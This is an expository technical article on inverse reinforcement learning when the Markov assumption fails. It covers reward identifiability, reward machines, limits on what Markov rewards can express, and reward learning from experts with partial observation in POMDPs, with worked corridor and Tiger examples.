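# Inverse reinforcement learning when the Markov assumption fails: memory, hidden states and variable-length actions

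## Inverse reinforcement learning and the Markov assumption

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer first writes the reward, a number that measures how good each situation is, and an algorithm then searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. In IRL, an observer watches a taxi driver, an animal or a program, assumes that it is at least roughly pursuing something, and tries to work out what. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed the problem in 1998. In Ramachandran and Amir's restatement (*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2007), the observer has a record of the agent's behaviour, a record of what the agent could sense, and a model of the environment. *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) notes that the term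 now also covers a family of methods.

Sometimes the observer is interested in the reward itself, for instance to model how an animal learns or how a poker opponent values money. More often the observer wants a machine that can do the same job, and a reward carries over to new surroundings better than a list of moves.

Part of the interest in IRL comes from people who want machines to learn human values. Nobody can write those values down as a formula, and even much smaller attempts go wrong. A cleaning robot that earns reward for each load of dirt it picks up can do best by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) points out that, for driving, a programmer would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Owain Evans and a co-author, writing on the Alignment Forum (a web forum for research on AI safety), describe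 IRL as a proposed way round this problem and name Russell as its most notable proponent. The proposal is only as good as the assumptions that connect behaviour to values. A good deal of what people care about depends on what happened earlier, such as whose turn it was last time, whether a promise came before the act, or whether the patient has already had the dose. Standard IRL cannot take any of this into account unless the observer has already included it in the description of the present.

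### Markov decision processes, and a corridor

The usual model of the environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities T(s, a, s′) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The reward likewise depends only on the present state and perhaps the action and next state.

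A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In its simplest form it assigns one action to each state. The value of a policy π from a state s is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\dots \mid s_0=s,\ \pi\right]$$

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Q* denotes these values when the agent behaves optimally from the next step on, and an optimal policy picks an action with the highest Q* in every state. A finite MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, so the agent gains nothing by remembering earlier states and actions.

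Most of what follows uses a small example, a corridor of three cells with a coffee machine on the left, an empty cell in the middle and an office on the right. The agent starts in the middle cell, the only place where it has a choice, and can go left or right. From the coffee machine it can only return to the middle, and the run ends when it enters the office.

### Which rewards fit the behaviour

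Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterised all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Their condition takes a few lines to derive. Let the reward depend only on the state, so that R is a list of numbers, one per state. Let P_a be the matrix whose rows give the next-state probabilities under action a, and relabel the actions so that a* names the expert's choice in every state. The value of the expert's policy satisfies V = R + γP_{a*}V, and solving for V gives (I − γP_{a*})⁻¹R. The expert's action is optimal exactly when no other action leads to better next states on average, that is, when P_{a*}V is at least P_aV in every state and for every alternative a. Put the expression for V into that inequality and the result is

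$$(P_{a^*}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a^*})^{-1}R \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

Suppose an observer of the corridor sees the agent go straight to the office every time. Write r_C, r_M and r_O for the rewards of being in the coffee cell, the middle cell and the office. Going right leads to r_O and the end of the run. Going left first would lead to r_C, then r_M, and only then to r_O, two steps late. Ng and Russell's condition comes down to r_O ≥ r_C + γr_M + γ²r_O, or, with γ = 0.9,

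$$0.19\,r_O \ \ge\ r_C + 0.9\,r_M.$$

That is one inequality on three unknown numbers, and very different preferences satisfy it. The agent might value only the office (0, 0, 1). It might also like coffee a little, but not enough to reach the office late (0.1, 0, 1). Or it might dislike every cell equally and want the run to end (−1, −1, −1).

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, interpret the condition geometrically. Each inequality divides the space of possible rewards in half with a hyperplane through the origin, and IRL looks for a reward on the correct side of every hyperplane. In some problems, only the zero reward qualifies. In others, non-zero rewards qualify, but they all leave the expert's policy tied with some alternative. In the remaining problems, infinitely many rewards make the policy strictly best, even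 if rewards that differ only in scale are counted as one. Ng and Russell choose among these by preferring rewards that make the expert's action much better than the next best action, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. Both preferences are sensible, and they make the problem an efficient linear programme, but neither is evidence about the agent.

Optimality is also a lot to ask of a human being. Ramachandran and Amir replaced it with a softer assumption that most later work shares. The agent picks better actions more often, with probability

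$$P(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*(s,a',R)}}.$$

An agent of this kind is Boltzmann-rational. The number β measures how reliably it picks the better action. At zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches optimal behaviour. With this likelihood and a prior over rewards, Bayes' theorem turns a record of behaviour into a probability distribution over rewards. Ramachandran and Amir argue that the answer should be a distribution, and give a four-state problem in which three quite different rewards explain the same policy reasonably well. They also show that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully specified, Ng and Russell's older algorithm returns the most probable reward under a prior that expects most rewards to be near zero.

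Ramachandran and Amir calculate the probability of a whole record by multiplying the probabilities of the separate choices. They state that this requires the expert's policy to be stationary, meaning that it "does not change depending on the actions and observations made in previous time steps".

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assign probabilities to whole paths instead of single actions. They describe each path by counts of its features, such as miles of motorway or number of left turns, and choose the highest-entropy distribution over paths that reproduces the expert's average counts. If each action has only one possible outcome, a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its total reward. This path model can disagree with the action model, which assigns probabilities to single actions. If three equally good routes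 lead from A to B and two of them share their first stretch, the path model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action model gives one half to the separate route and one quarter to each of the others. Ziebart and colleagues fitted both models to data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering over 100,000 miles of driving on a network of more than 300,000 road segments. The path model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance, against 77.3% for the action model. The gain is modest, and the choice between the two models matters little for most of what follows.

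### What stays ambiguous even with unlimited data

A reward of zero everywhere satisfies Ng and Russell's condition for any policy, because it makes all actions equally good. The Boltzmann model usually rules this reward out, because a Boltzmann-rational agent with zero reward would choose actions at random, which real agents mostly don't do.

Another ambiguity remains. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, a "potential", to each state, and suppose we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along any path the additions cancel term by term, because the agent gains on entering a state what it loses, after discounting, on leaving. This leaves only −Φ of the starting state, which doesn't depend on what the agent does. Every action's Q in a given state shifts by the same amount, so the best action and the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999),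 in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced this as a way to speed up learning without changing what the agent ends up doing. They also proved that, apart from rescaling, any other change to the reward may alter the optimal policy unless one knows more about the MDP. For the undiscounted case, course slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition that the added rewards must sum to zero around every loop, whereas the robot with the dirt found a loop with a positive total reward.

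In the corridor, set Φ to 1 at the coffee machine and 0 elsewhere. The altered reward gives the agent 0.9 for stepping up to the machine and −1 for stepping away. The round trip's rewards, discounted back to the middle cell, sum to 0. Observing the agent therefore can't show whether its reward function favors arriving at the machine and penalizes leaving it by these amounts.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that a Boltzmann-rational agent's policy determines its reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution. S′-redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. For example, a penalty for slipping on ice can be replaced by a smaller penalty for every step on the ice, equal to the original penalty times the chance of slipping. *Partial Identifiability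 and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two rewards produce the same policy if and only if these two operations connect them, both for Boltzmann-rational agents and for agents that follow a causal version of the maximum-entropy model.

In the corridor, three moves can carry a reward: left from the middle, right from the middle, and back from the coffee machine. Transitions are deterministic, so S′-redistribution has no effect. The potentials of the coffee cell and the middle cell can be chosen freely, which accounts for two of the reward's three degrees of freedom. Unlimited data determine only the third, the advantage of right over left, because the observer has just one choice probability to learn from. To determine the reward up to a constant, the observer has to see the agent under other conditions, and sufficiently different environments or two different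 discount rates can be enough.

### An errand that needs memory

So far the problem has been too many rewards, but behaviour with the opposite problem is easy to find. Suppose that every morning the agent starts in the middle cell, goes left to the coffee machine, returns to the middle, and then goes right to the office. It takes two different actions in the same cell.

Under any Markov reward, whether on cells, moves or transitions, Q*(middle, left) and Q*(middle, right) are expected discounted sums of future reward. The agent's past affects neither where it can go from the middle cell nor what reward it will receive, so both values are the same on the second visit as on the first. The probability p that a Boltzmann-rational agent goes left is therefore also the same on both visits. The chance of seeing left and then right is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter. Over ten mornings it is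 at most 1 in 4¹⁰, a little under one in a million, whatever the reward, discount factor or β.

An observer can still fit a Markov reward to this behaviour without getting an error. The best fit is p = ½, which describes an agent that is indifferent between coffee and office. Someone watching the agent would be very unlikely to conclude that. Assuming strict optimality also implies indifference. For going right to be optimal, the corridor's rewards must satisfy 0.19r_O ≥ r_C + 0.9r_M. Going left is optimal when the inequality is reversed, because shuttling forever between the middle cell and the machine must then be worth at least as much as the office. If both actions are optimal, the two sides are equal.

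The maximum-entropy model does no better. Each extra trip to the machine multiplies a path's probability by the same factor, and to match the expert's average of one trip per run, that factor must be ½. The fitted model then skips the coffee on half of all mornings, makes one trip on a quarter of them, and makes two or more on the remaining quarter. It reproduces the average number of visits to each cell, but not the expert's pattern of getting coffee exactly once per run.

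One morning proves little, since an indifferent agent would produce the same path a quarter of the time. The same path repeated regularly over many mornings rules out a Markov reward on cells, with one exception. An agent with a fixed number of steps left may act differently on its second visit simply because it has less time. In that case the state should include a clock, which is already a kind of memory. The errand is evidence that the agent's choice depends on something the three cells leave out. It could be a remembered goal, a fact about the world that the observer cannot see, a routine or a change of mind.

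The simplest repair is one bit of memory, which is 0 until the agent reaches the coffee machine and 1 from then on. The state is now a pair: the cell and the bit. The middle cell has become two states, "middle, no coffee yet" and "middle, coffee in hand". Give the agent a reward of 1 for stepping into the office with the bit at 1, and nothing for anything else. With γ = 0.9 the values are:

| State | Q* of going left | Q* of going right |
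|---|---|---|
| Middle, no coffee yet | 0.81 | 0 |
| Middle, coffee in hand | 0.81 | 1 |

Left is better before the coffee and right is better after it. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 10 makes both observed choices with probability 0.87 on one morning, and with probability of about a quarter on each of ten mornings in a row. The ten-morning probability is about 260,000 times the highest possible under any Markov reward on cells.

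The reward is Markov again on the pairs, because both the next pair and the reward depend only on the present pair and the action. Everything in the earlier sections therefore still applies, including the optimality condition, the Boltzmann likelihood and the ambiguity. There is more ambiguity than before. Five moves can now carry a reward, but the data fix only two numbers and leave the potentials on three states free. Each of these last two counts has gone up by one.

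A reward machine generalizes the bit. It is a finite-state machine that reads events and emits rewards, and its states, called nodes here to distinguish them from environment states, store the memory needed to compute the reward. A labelling function supplies the events by mapping environment states to words such as "coffee" and "office". The corridor's machine has two working nodes. The event "coffee" moves it from the first to the second, and the event "office" ends the run, with a reward of 1 if the machine is in the second node and no reward if it is in the first. Pairing each environment state with each node gives the product MDP, an ordinary MDP in which the errand's reward depends only on the current state and action. Reward machines thus relax the assumption that reward depends only on the current environment state and action, but they can only account for history that fits in a finite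 memory.

If the state included the whole history, every reward would be Markov. But no state would recur within a run, so the agent could never act inconsistently in the same state, and every behaviour would fit some reward. Explaining the behaviour therefore requires finding how little memory is enough.

### What Markov rewards cannot express

Researchers in automated planning met this problem long before it reached IRL. They study decision processes with non-Markovian rewards, in which the reward depends on the sequence of states the agent has passed through. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards*, which went online in 2012 but is older, traces the idea to work from 1992 and 1996. The motivation it gives is that many desirable behaviours are easier to state as properties of a sequence of states than of a single state. The traditional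 remedy, as in the corridor, is to expand the states until they hold enough history to fix the reward, and then solve an ordinary MDP.

Expanding the states by hand can be very difficult, as *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards* (online since 2013) notes. Planners therefore wrote the reward in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until", and had a program build the expanded states from the formula. Some translations take more effort but produce a smaller MDP. In all of this work the planner knows the formula, whereas an IRL observer has only the behaviour and must find both the reward and the memory behind it.

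More recently, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied the limits of Markov rewards in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine Alice, who has a task in mind, and Bob, who will maximise whatever reward she gives him. The task can be a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies from better to worse, or an ordering of trajectories. For each form, they prove that some environments have tasks that no Markov reward can express.

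One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions, and Alice wants Bob to choose a different action in each state. Two policies are acceptable: action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, or the reverse. Suppose some Markov reward makes both policies optimal. Since each state gets action 1 under one policy and action 2 under the other, both actions must be optimal in both states. Then taking the same action in both states is also optimal, which Alice doesn't want. Similarly, if the task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid, no Markov reward can place the four acceptable policies, one for each direction, above all others.

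This failure differs from the one in the corridor, where no memoryless policy completes the errand reliably. Bob needs no memory to carry out Alice's task, since either acceptable policy is a plain rule from states to actions, but no Markov reward makes exactly those policies optimal. Abel and colleagues' result should still worry an IRL observer who pools several demonstrators. If one expert follows "1 here, 2 there" and another follows "2 here, 1 there", a single reward that makes both policies optimal will also make optimal two policies that neither expert would adopt.

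Such tasks also arise outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions, and tested whether a Markov reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, a Markov reward could not express some of the sets, and the share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The test uses a linear programme to compare the acceptable policies with those that differ from them in a single action. In polynomial time, it either finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists.

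Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments but no single Markov reward that works in all of them, so a reward may not carry over to a new environment. They cite a finding by MacGlashan and others that the rewards people give while training a learner tend to depend on the learner's whole policy, not just its current state. If this holds widely, human feedback is not Markov.

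The theorems cover finite environments, deterministic policies and a fixed discount factor, and Abel and colleagues left rewards that depend on history to later work. They also gave examples of tasks that no Markov reward can express, but no general criterion for identifying such tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markov reward to express three ways of ranking policies: by several objectives, by risk, and by what the agent could do as well as what it does.

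### Time, routines and hidden states

The standard model assumes, among other things, that reward doesn't depend on history and that every action takes one time step. A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) drops the second assumption and lets the time between decisions vary, possibly at random. If an action takes τ steps, the value of what follows is discounted by a factor of γ^τ, so an agent may choose a small reward it can reach quickly over a large one that takes longer. An observer who ignores the durations would conclude that the agent values the small reward more.

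The standard model also assumes that the agent makes a new decision at every step, which people seldom do. Someone who sets out to "fetch a coffee and go to work" makes one decision and then carries it out. An option models this behaviour as a routine with its own policy and stopping rule, which the agent can choose as if it were a single action. Because options run for different lengths of time, an agent that chooses among them in an MDP faces an SMDP. An observer who sees only the single steps can mistake a step in the middle of an option for a puzzling new choice, when the agent is still carrying out its earlier decision.

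Finally, the standard model lets the agent see the state. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it receives observations that only partly reveal it: a robot's sensor picks up a wall but not which corridor the wall is in, and a doctor sees the symptoms and not the disease. The best such an agent can do is to keep a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden states given everything it has observed and done so far. After each action a and observation o it updates the belief b by Bayes' theorem,

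$$b'(s')\ \propto\ P(o\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

and it decides on the basis of the belief instead of the state, as lecture slides from the University of Washington put it. The belief holds everything in the agent's past that bears on its future, so a POMDP is in effect an MDP whose states are beliefs. That is a tidy reduction on paper. In practice there are infinitely many possible beliefs, and the same slides report that full POMDP methods had worked only for very small sets of states, observations and actions.

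A belief is also a kind of memory. An agent that returns to the same cell after learning something may well act differently there, even if its reward is Markov. This makes IRL harder because the observer sees the agent's moves but not its beliefs, and has to reconstruct what the agent believed when it made each move before inferring anything about the reward.

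## Experts who see only part of the state

Tiger, a standard POMDP test problem, shows what reconstructing an agent's beliefs involves. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives +10. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, a new round begins with the tiger behind a random door.

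The reward is Markov in the hidden state, because it depends only on where the tiger is and what the agent does. But the agent has to decide on the basis of its belief. If it gives probability p to the tiger being on the left, opening the right-hand door earns 10p − 100(1 − p) on average, which is 110p − 100. The same averaging works in any POMDP:

$$R(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

The reward for a belief is therefore linear in the belief. This helps the observer a lot, because there are infinitely many beliefs but only one unknown number per state and action. It also limits what the reward can express. An agent that liked being certain, no matter what it was certain of, would need a reward that is higher at both ends of the scale than in the middle, and no linear function has that shape.

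At the start of a round p is ½, and opening either door would lose 45 on average. One growl from the left raises p to 0.85, but opening the right-hand door would still lose 6.5 on average. A second growl from the left raises p to 0.97, and opening that door would then earn 6.7 on average. If the second growl comes from the right, p falls back to ½. With γ = 0.75, the best policy is to listen until two more growls have come from one side than from the other, and then to open the door on the opposite side.

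Someone who records only the latest sound and the next action will find this behaviour erratic. After a growl from the left, the agent sometimes listens again and sometimes opens the right-hand door. Its choice depends on the history of sounds, although its reward does not. A fixed rule from beliefs to actions explains everything it does, and the agent holds only five different beliefs.

An expert's behavior can also reveal more about its rewards when it sees only part of the state. An agent that saw the tiger would open the other door every time, and the observer would learn little more than that it prefers the prize to the tiger. If the agent has to listen for the tiger, its choices also show how much risk it accepts. Suppose the observer already knows that listening carries a penalty of 1 and that the prize is worth 10. Solving the problem for different tiger penalties shows that waiting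 for a lead of two growls is optimal only if the penalty is between about 34 and 164. With a smaller penalty the agent would open a door after one growl, and with a larger one it would wait for a lead of three.

### When the observer has the expert's whole policy

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) extends Ng and Russell's method to experts who see only part of the state. It builds on Choi and Kim's shorter 2009 conference paper. The observer knows the whole POMDP except its reward and looks for a reward that makes the expert's policy optimal.

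In the easier of their two settings, the observer has the policy itself. This can happen in practice. A company may have a spoken dialogue system whose rules engineers wrote by hand, and still not know how those rules trade off successful calls, failed calls and tedious questions.

Choi and Kim write the policy as a finite-state controller, which has a finite set of memory states. Each memory state specifies one action and, for every observation that may follow, the next memory state. In Tiger, the expert's controller has five memory states. The agent listens in three of them ("no lead", "left leads by one" and "right leads by one") and opens a door in the other two. A reward machine also steps through a finite memory as events come in, but it outputs rewards instead of actions. The agent in Tiger needs memory to act well, even though its reward depends only on the current state and action.

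Write a_n for the action in memory state n, and η(n, z) for the memory state that follows observation z. The value of being in memory state n when the hidden state is s satisfies

$$V(n,s)=R(s,a_n)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a_n,s')\sum_z P(z\mid s',a_n)\,V(\eta(n,z),s').$$

These equations are linear in the values and the reward, so the values V(n, s) that solve them are linear in the reward R, and so is their average over the belief. Requiring the expert's policy to be at least as good as a given alternative at a given belief therefore puts a linear inequality on R, of the same type as Ng and Russell's.

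A POMDP produces too many inequalities to check. A finite MDP has finitely many states and finitely many deterministic rules from states to actions, but a POMDP has infinitely many beliefs, and infinitely many policies because a controller can have any number of memory states. Choi and Kim therefore check only the beliefs that the expert reaches from its starting belief, and they try three sets of alternative policies, each smaller than the one before.

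The most direct approach is to compare the expert with every one-step deviation, in which the agent takes a different action or moves to different memory states afterwards at some memory state, then follows the expert's controller again. With N memory states, A actions and Z observations, there are N·A·N^Z such deviations, or 375 in Tiger. Hansen proved that if a controller is not optimal, one round of dynamic programming produces new memory states that improve its value at some belief. It is therefore enough to compare the expert with the A·N^Z memory states that such a round can produce, or 75 in Tiger. The witness theorem reduces the set further by making it possible to change the successor for only one observation at a time. When the expert uses every action, at most N²·Z candidates remain, and Choi and Kim needed 39 in Tiger.

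The reduction matters because the first two counts grow exponentially with the number of observations. A navigation problem called Heaven/Hell, with 20 states and 11 observations, has 4.6 × 10¹⁵ one-step deviations and 2.6 × 10¹⁴ candidates from dynamic programming. The witness theorem leaves 3,260, and the linear programme took about six seconds.

None of the three selections guarantees that the expert's policy is optimal under the resulting reward. Every reward that makes the policy optimal passes the tests, but a reward can also pass them when some larger controller would do better. The expert's controller also contains no instructions for beliefs the expert never reaches, and the observer cannot recover them.

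Choi and Kim choose among the remaining rewards as Ng and Russell did, preferring those that are mostly zero and that give the expert's policy a wide margin over the alternatives. They judge the result by how well a policy trained on the learned reward scores on the true one, since comparing the rewards number by number would be misleading. In Tiger, lowering the prize from 10 to 5.68 leaves the best policy unchanged. Changing the penalty for listening to a gain of 3.05 produces a reward that is numerically closer to the true one, but it changes the best policy and lowers the resulting policy's value from 1.93 to 1.02.

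The learned reward produced a policy as good as the expert's in four of the five test problems. The exception was Rock Sample, the largest, with 129 states, in which a rover uses a noisy sensor to decide which rocks are worth collecting. There the new policy scored 13.42 less than the expert's 21.11. The expert's policy was still optimal under the learned reward, as the inequalities required, but many rewards satisfied them, and the preference for wide margins and zeros led to a poor one.

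Heaven/Hell is very similar to the coffee errand. The agent always knows its own position, but not which of two exits is heaven (+1) and which is hell (−1). A priest at the end of a side passage can tell it. The expert walks down the passage, hears the answer, comes back through the same cells and goes to heaven. It therefore takes different actions in the same cell depending on whether it has heard the answer, just as the agent in the corridor did depending on whether it had the coffee.

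Choi and Kim's method found a reward that made the expert's policy optimal but differed from the true reward, which is zero everywhere except at the two exits. The learned reward gives +1 for moves along the expert's route, to the priest and then to heaven. In the original maze, both rewards lead to equally good behaviour. If told at the start where heaven was, an agent with the true reward would skip the priest, while one with the learned reward would probably still make the detour. The belief model lets an observer explain the visit as a search for information, but it doesn't rule out the explanation that the expert values the visit itself.

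### When the observer has only a record

More often the observer has a record of what the expert observed and did. The observer starts from the expert's initial belief and applies Bayes' theorem at each step to compute the expert's belief at the time of each action. Choi and Kim then write the reward as a weighted sum of known features, such as "at the goal" or "sampling a bad rock", and search for the weights.

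The observer guesses some weights, solves the POMDP to find the best policy for them, and compares that policy with the expert's. It then repeats these steps with new weights, which must make the expert look better than every policy found so far. The search stops when the latest policy does about as well as the expert, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Choi and Kim tried three ways of comparing the expert's policy with other policies. The max-margin method between values compares their total rewards, at the starting belief and at other beliefs in the record, and needs only a linear programme. The max-margin method between feature expectations compares the discounted amount of each feature that a policy is expected to collect, and looks for weights that give the expert the largest lead over the closest other policy. The projection method replaces this optimisation with a geometric step that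 needs less computation. It finds the point nearest to the expert's feature totals on a line between earlier results, and uses the direction from that point to the expert's totals as the new weights.

The last two methods come from Abbeel and Ng's work on MDPs and rest on a simple bound. If μ_E and μ are the feature totals of the expert and of another policy, and the weights α have length at most 1, then

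$$|\alpha^\top\mu_E-\alpha^\top\mu|\ \le\ \lVert\mu_E-\mu\rVert .$$

A policy that collects nearly the same features as the expert is therefore nearly as good, whatever the true reward weights are. This helps when the goal is to have a robot do the job, but it helps less when the goal is to learn what the expert values, because a method can match the expert's performance without finding the expert's weights.

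With 2,000 recorded runs per problem, both feature-based methods matched the expert on the four smaller problems. The value-based method was less reliable. In Heaven/Hell with one feature per state, it scored 5.70 against the expert's 8.64, although those features could represent the true reward exactly. In Rock Sample with 1,024 features, it scored −26.42, while the other two scored 17.83 and 19.05. All three came within about 1.1 of the expert's score when Choi and Kim supplied just 11 features, which grouped together the states and actions with the same true reward, but choosing such features requires already knowing a good deal about the reward.

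Computing time is the larger obstacle. On Rock Sample with 1,024 features, the value-based method took more than eight hours, whereas the linear programme for the known controller took under four seconds. With a known controller there is no POMDP to solve, but the loop has to solve one for every guess at the weights. Solving these POMDPs took 79% of the running time on average and more than 99% in some runs. Choi and Kim add that the guesses tend to be harder to solve for than the true reward, because complicated rewards lead to complicated policies.

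### Larger problems

Two later papers tackle this bottleneck: *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) and *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (Djeumou, Ellis and colleagues, 2023). In both, Djeumou and colleagues also drop the max-margin approach, arguing that it handles imperfect demonstrations poorly and works best when one reward is clearly better than the others.

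In its place they use causal entropy to measure how likely the demonstrations are. When outcomes are random, Ziebart and colleagues' path model makes the probability of an action depend on what happens afterwards, which the agent could not have known. Causal entropy conditions each action only on what came before it:

$$H=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

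The method looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that earn the expert's average reward. This is the policy whose actions are as random as the demonstrations allow. The method again works in a loop. It first holds the reward fixed and finds the policy that maximises entropy plus reward, which Djeumou and colleagues call the forward problem. It then adjusts the reward, giving more weight to features that the expert collects more of than the current policy does.

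For an MDP the forward problem is convex, so a solver that keeps improving its answer will end up at the best one. To see what goes wrong in a POMDP, let μ(s) be the discounted number of visits to the hidden state s, ν(s, a) the number of times the agent takes action a there, and σ(a | z) the probability of choosing a after observation z. The entropy is concave in the first two quantities and the reward is linear in them. But they also have to satisfy

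$$\nu(s,a)=\mu(s)\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,\sigma(a\mid z).$$

This equation forces the agent to behave the same way in two hidden states that look the same to it. The equation multiplies two unknowns, μ and σ, which makes the problem nonconvex.

Djeumou and colleagues handle the product with sequential convex programming. They start from a policy, replace the product with its linear approximation near that policy, and solve the resulting linear programme. Heavily penalised extra variables ensure the programme has a solution, and a limit on how far any action probability may move keeps the approximation accurate. The algorithm then calculates how often the new policy actually visits each state. If the true objective has improved, it keeps the new policy and loosens the limit. Otherwise, it returns to the old policy and tightens the limit. Under suitable conditions, the algorithm converges to a local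 optimum, which may not be the best policy overall.

So far σ has depended only on the latest observation, and such a policy would do badly in Tiger. Djeumou and colleagues add memory by pairing each hidden state with a memory state of a controller, just as a product MDP pairs environment states with nodes. A memoryless policy on the larger problem is then a finite-memory policy on the original one. In a small maze, the best reward found rose from 39.24 without memory to 44.98 with three memory states and 46.32 with ten. SARSOP, a solver that plans over beliefs, found a policy with a reward of 47.83.

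The comparison looks different on larger problems. In Rock, an agent looks for a valuable rock among dangerous ones. In the other three games, it intercepts a moving opponent, evades one, or slips past two unnoticed. The last two columns of the table give the time and the reward achieved. All of Djeumou and colleagues' policies in the table are memoryless.

| Problem | States | Observations | Djeumou and colleagues | SARSOP |
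|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 17 | 11 | 0.1 s, 39.24 | 0.24 s, 47.83 |
| Rock | 550 | 67 | 12.2 s, 19.68 | 0.05 s, 19.83 |
| Intercept, slippery ground | 1,321 | 1,025 | 13.2 s, 19.81 | 81.2 s, 19.81 |
| Evade, small grid | 2,081 | 1,089 | 26.3 s, 97.3 | 3,600 s, 97.3 |
| Avoid, large grid | 19,797 | 3,164 | 3,503 s, 9.72 | no policy in an hour |
| Evade, large grid | 36,361 | 18,383 | 3,600 s, 94.97 | no policy in an hour |

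SARSOP is much faster on Rock, and the new algorithm is faster only on problems with more than a thousand states. The increase in size over Choi and Kim's largest problem is still more than a hundredfold. However, these times are for solving one POMDP with a known reward. Learning a reward means solving a new forward problem after every adjustment, so a problem that takes an hour to solve once still takes a long time to learn from, even though each solve starts from the previous policy.

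### Telling the learner part of the task

Djeumou and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who knows more than the learner will. For example, a robot that sees only the nearest walls may have to learn a route from a person with a map. Even with the correct reward, the robot's best behaviour may differ from the demonstration, and the robot may be unable to collect the same features whatever it does.

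Their remedy is side information written in temporal logic. Someone who knows the task supplies a formula, such as "never enter a trap", and the minimum probability with which the policy must satisfy it. (A later section covers the separate problem of learning the formula from demonstrations.) The algorithm translates the formula into an automaton, pairs the automaton's states with those of the POMDP, and finds the pairs from which the formula is certain to hold. Requiring the policy to reach one of those pairs with at least the given probability adds a few constraints to the linear programme.

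In the maze experiments, the learner saw only the walls around its cell and slipped 10% of the time. Ten demonstrations came from an expert that saw its exact position, and ten from an expert with the learner's limited view and 15 memory states. With no requirement to avoid the traps, a memoryless learner did 57% worse with the fully sighted expert's demonstrations than with the other expert's. Giving the learner ten memory states reduced the gap to 18%. When the learner had to avoid the traps with probability at least 0.9, it did about equally well with either expert.

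The benefit varied with the task. In Avoid, the game of slipping past two opponents, the learner failed without a formula and learned an optimal policy with one. In Intercept, the formula made no difference, because the reward features already captured the whole task.

It is less clear how much the formula helps to interpret the demonstrations. Djeumou and colleagues ran the maze experiment without any demonstrations, using only the formula, which required avoiding traps, and the true cost of each step. The resulting policy earned 47.83, the best possible reward. In that maze, the formula and the step cost defined the whole task, so there was nothing left to infer from behaviour.

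Their robot experiment raises a similar doubt. A person drove a simulated ground vehicle through a village ten times, preferring road to grass and grass to gravel. The model had 3,350 states and 944 observations, and the vehicle could see only the cells within a radius of four and identified the terrain correctly 90% of the time. The formula required the learner to keep off gravel until it reached the goal, with probability at least 0.9. The learner avoided the gravel when it had the formula and drove across it otherwise. But the person had often driven across gravel too, so the formula corrected the demonstrations. That is useful if the aim is a well-behaved vehicle, but an observer trying to find out what the driver cared about would have to treat the driving on gravel as evidence.

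### When the observer's view is blocked

A different problem arises when the expert sees the full state but the observer does not. Suppose a taxi driver knows exactly where she is, but her GPS signal drops out for ten minutes and the observer doesn't know which streets she took. Her choices depend on the true state, so the observer is missing only part of her route and doesn't have to infer her beliefs. More complete tracking would fill that gap, but it would not reveal the beliefs of an expert who sees only part of the state. Without it, the natural approach is to average over the routes she might have taken, weighted by how likely each one is under the current estimate of her reward. Kitani and colleagues (*Activity Forecasting*, 2012) and Bogert and Doshi, who from 2014 studied robots that pass out of sight, worked on incomplete records of this kind. Djeumou and colleagues regard both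 as special cases of the POMDP problem. They note that Kitani and colleagues predict the expert's future path but do not compute a policy that behaves like the expert, and that Bogert and Doshi assume that each state is either fully visible to the observer or fully hidden.

### What the observer has to know already

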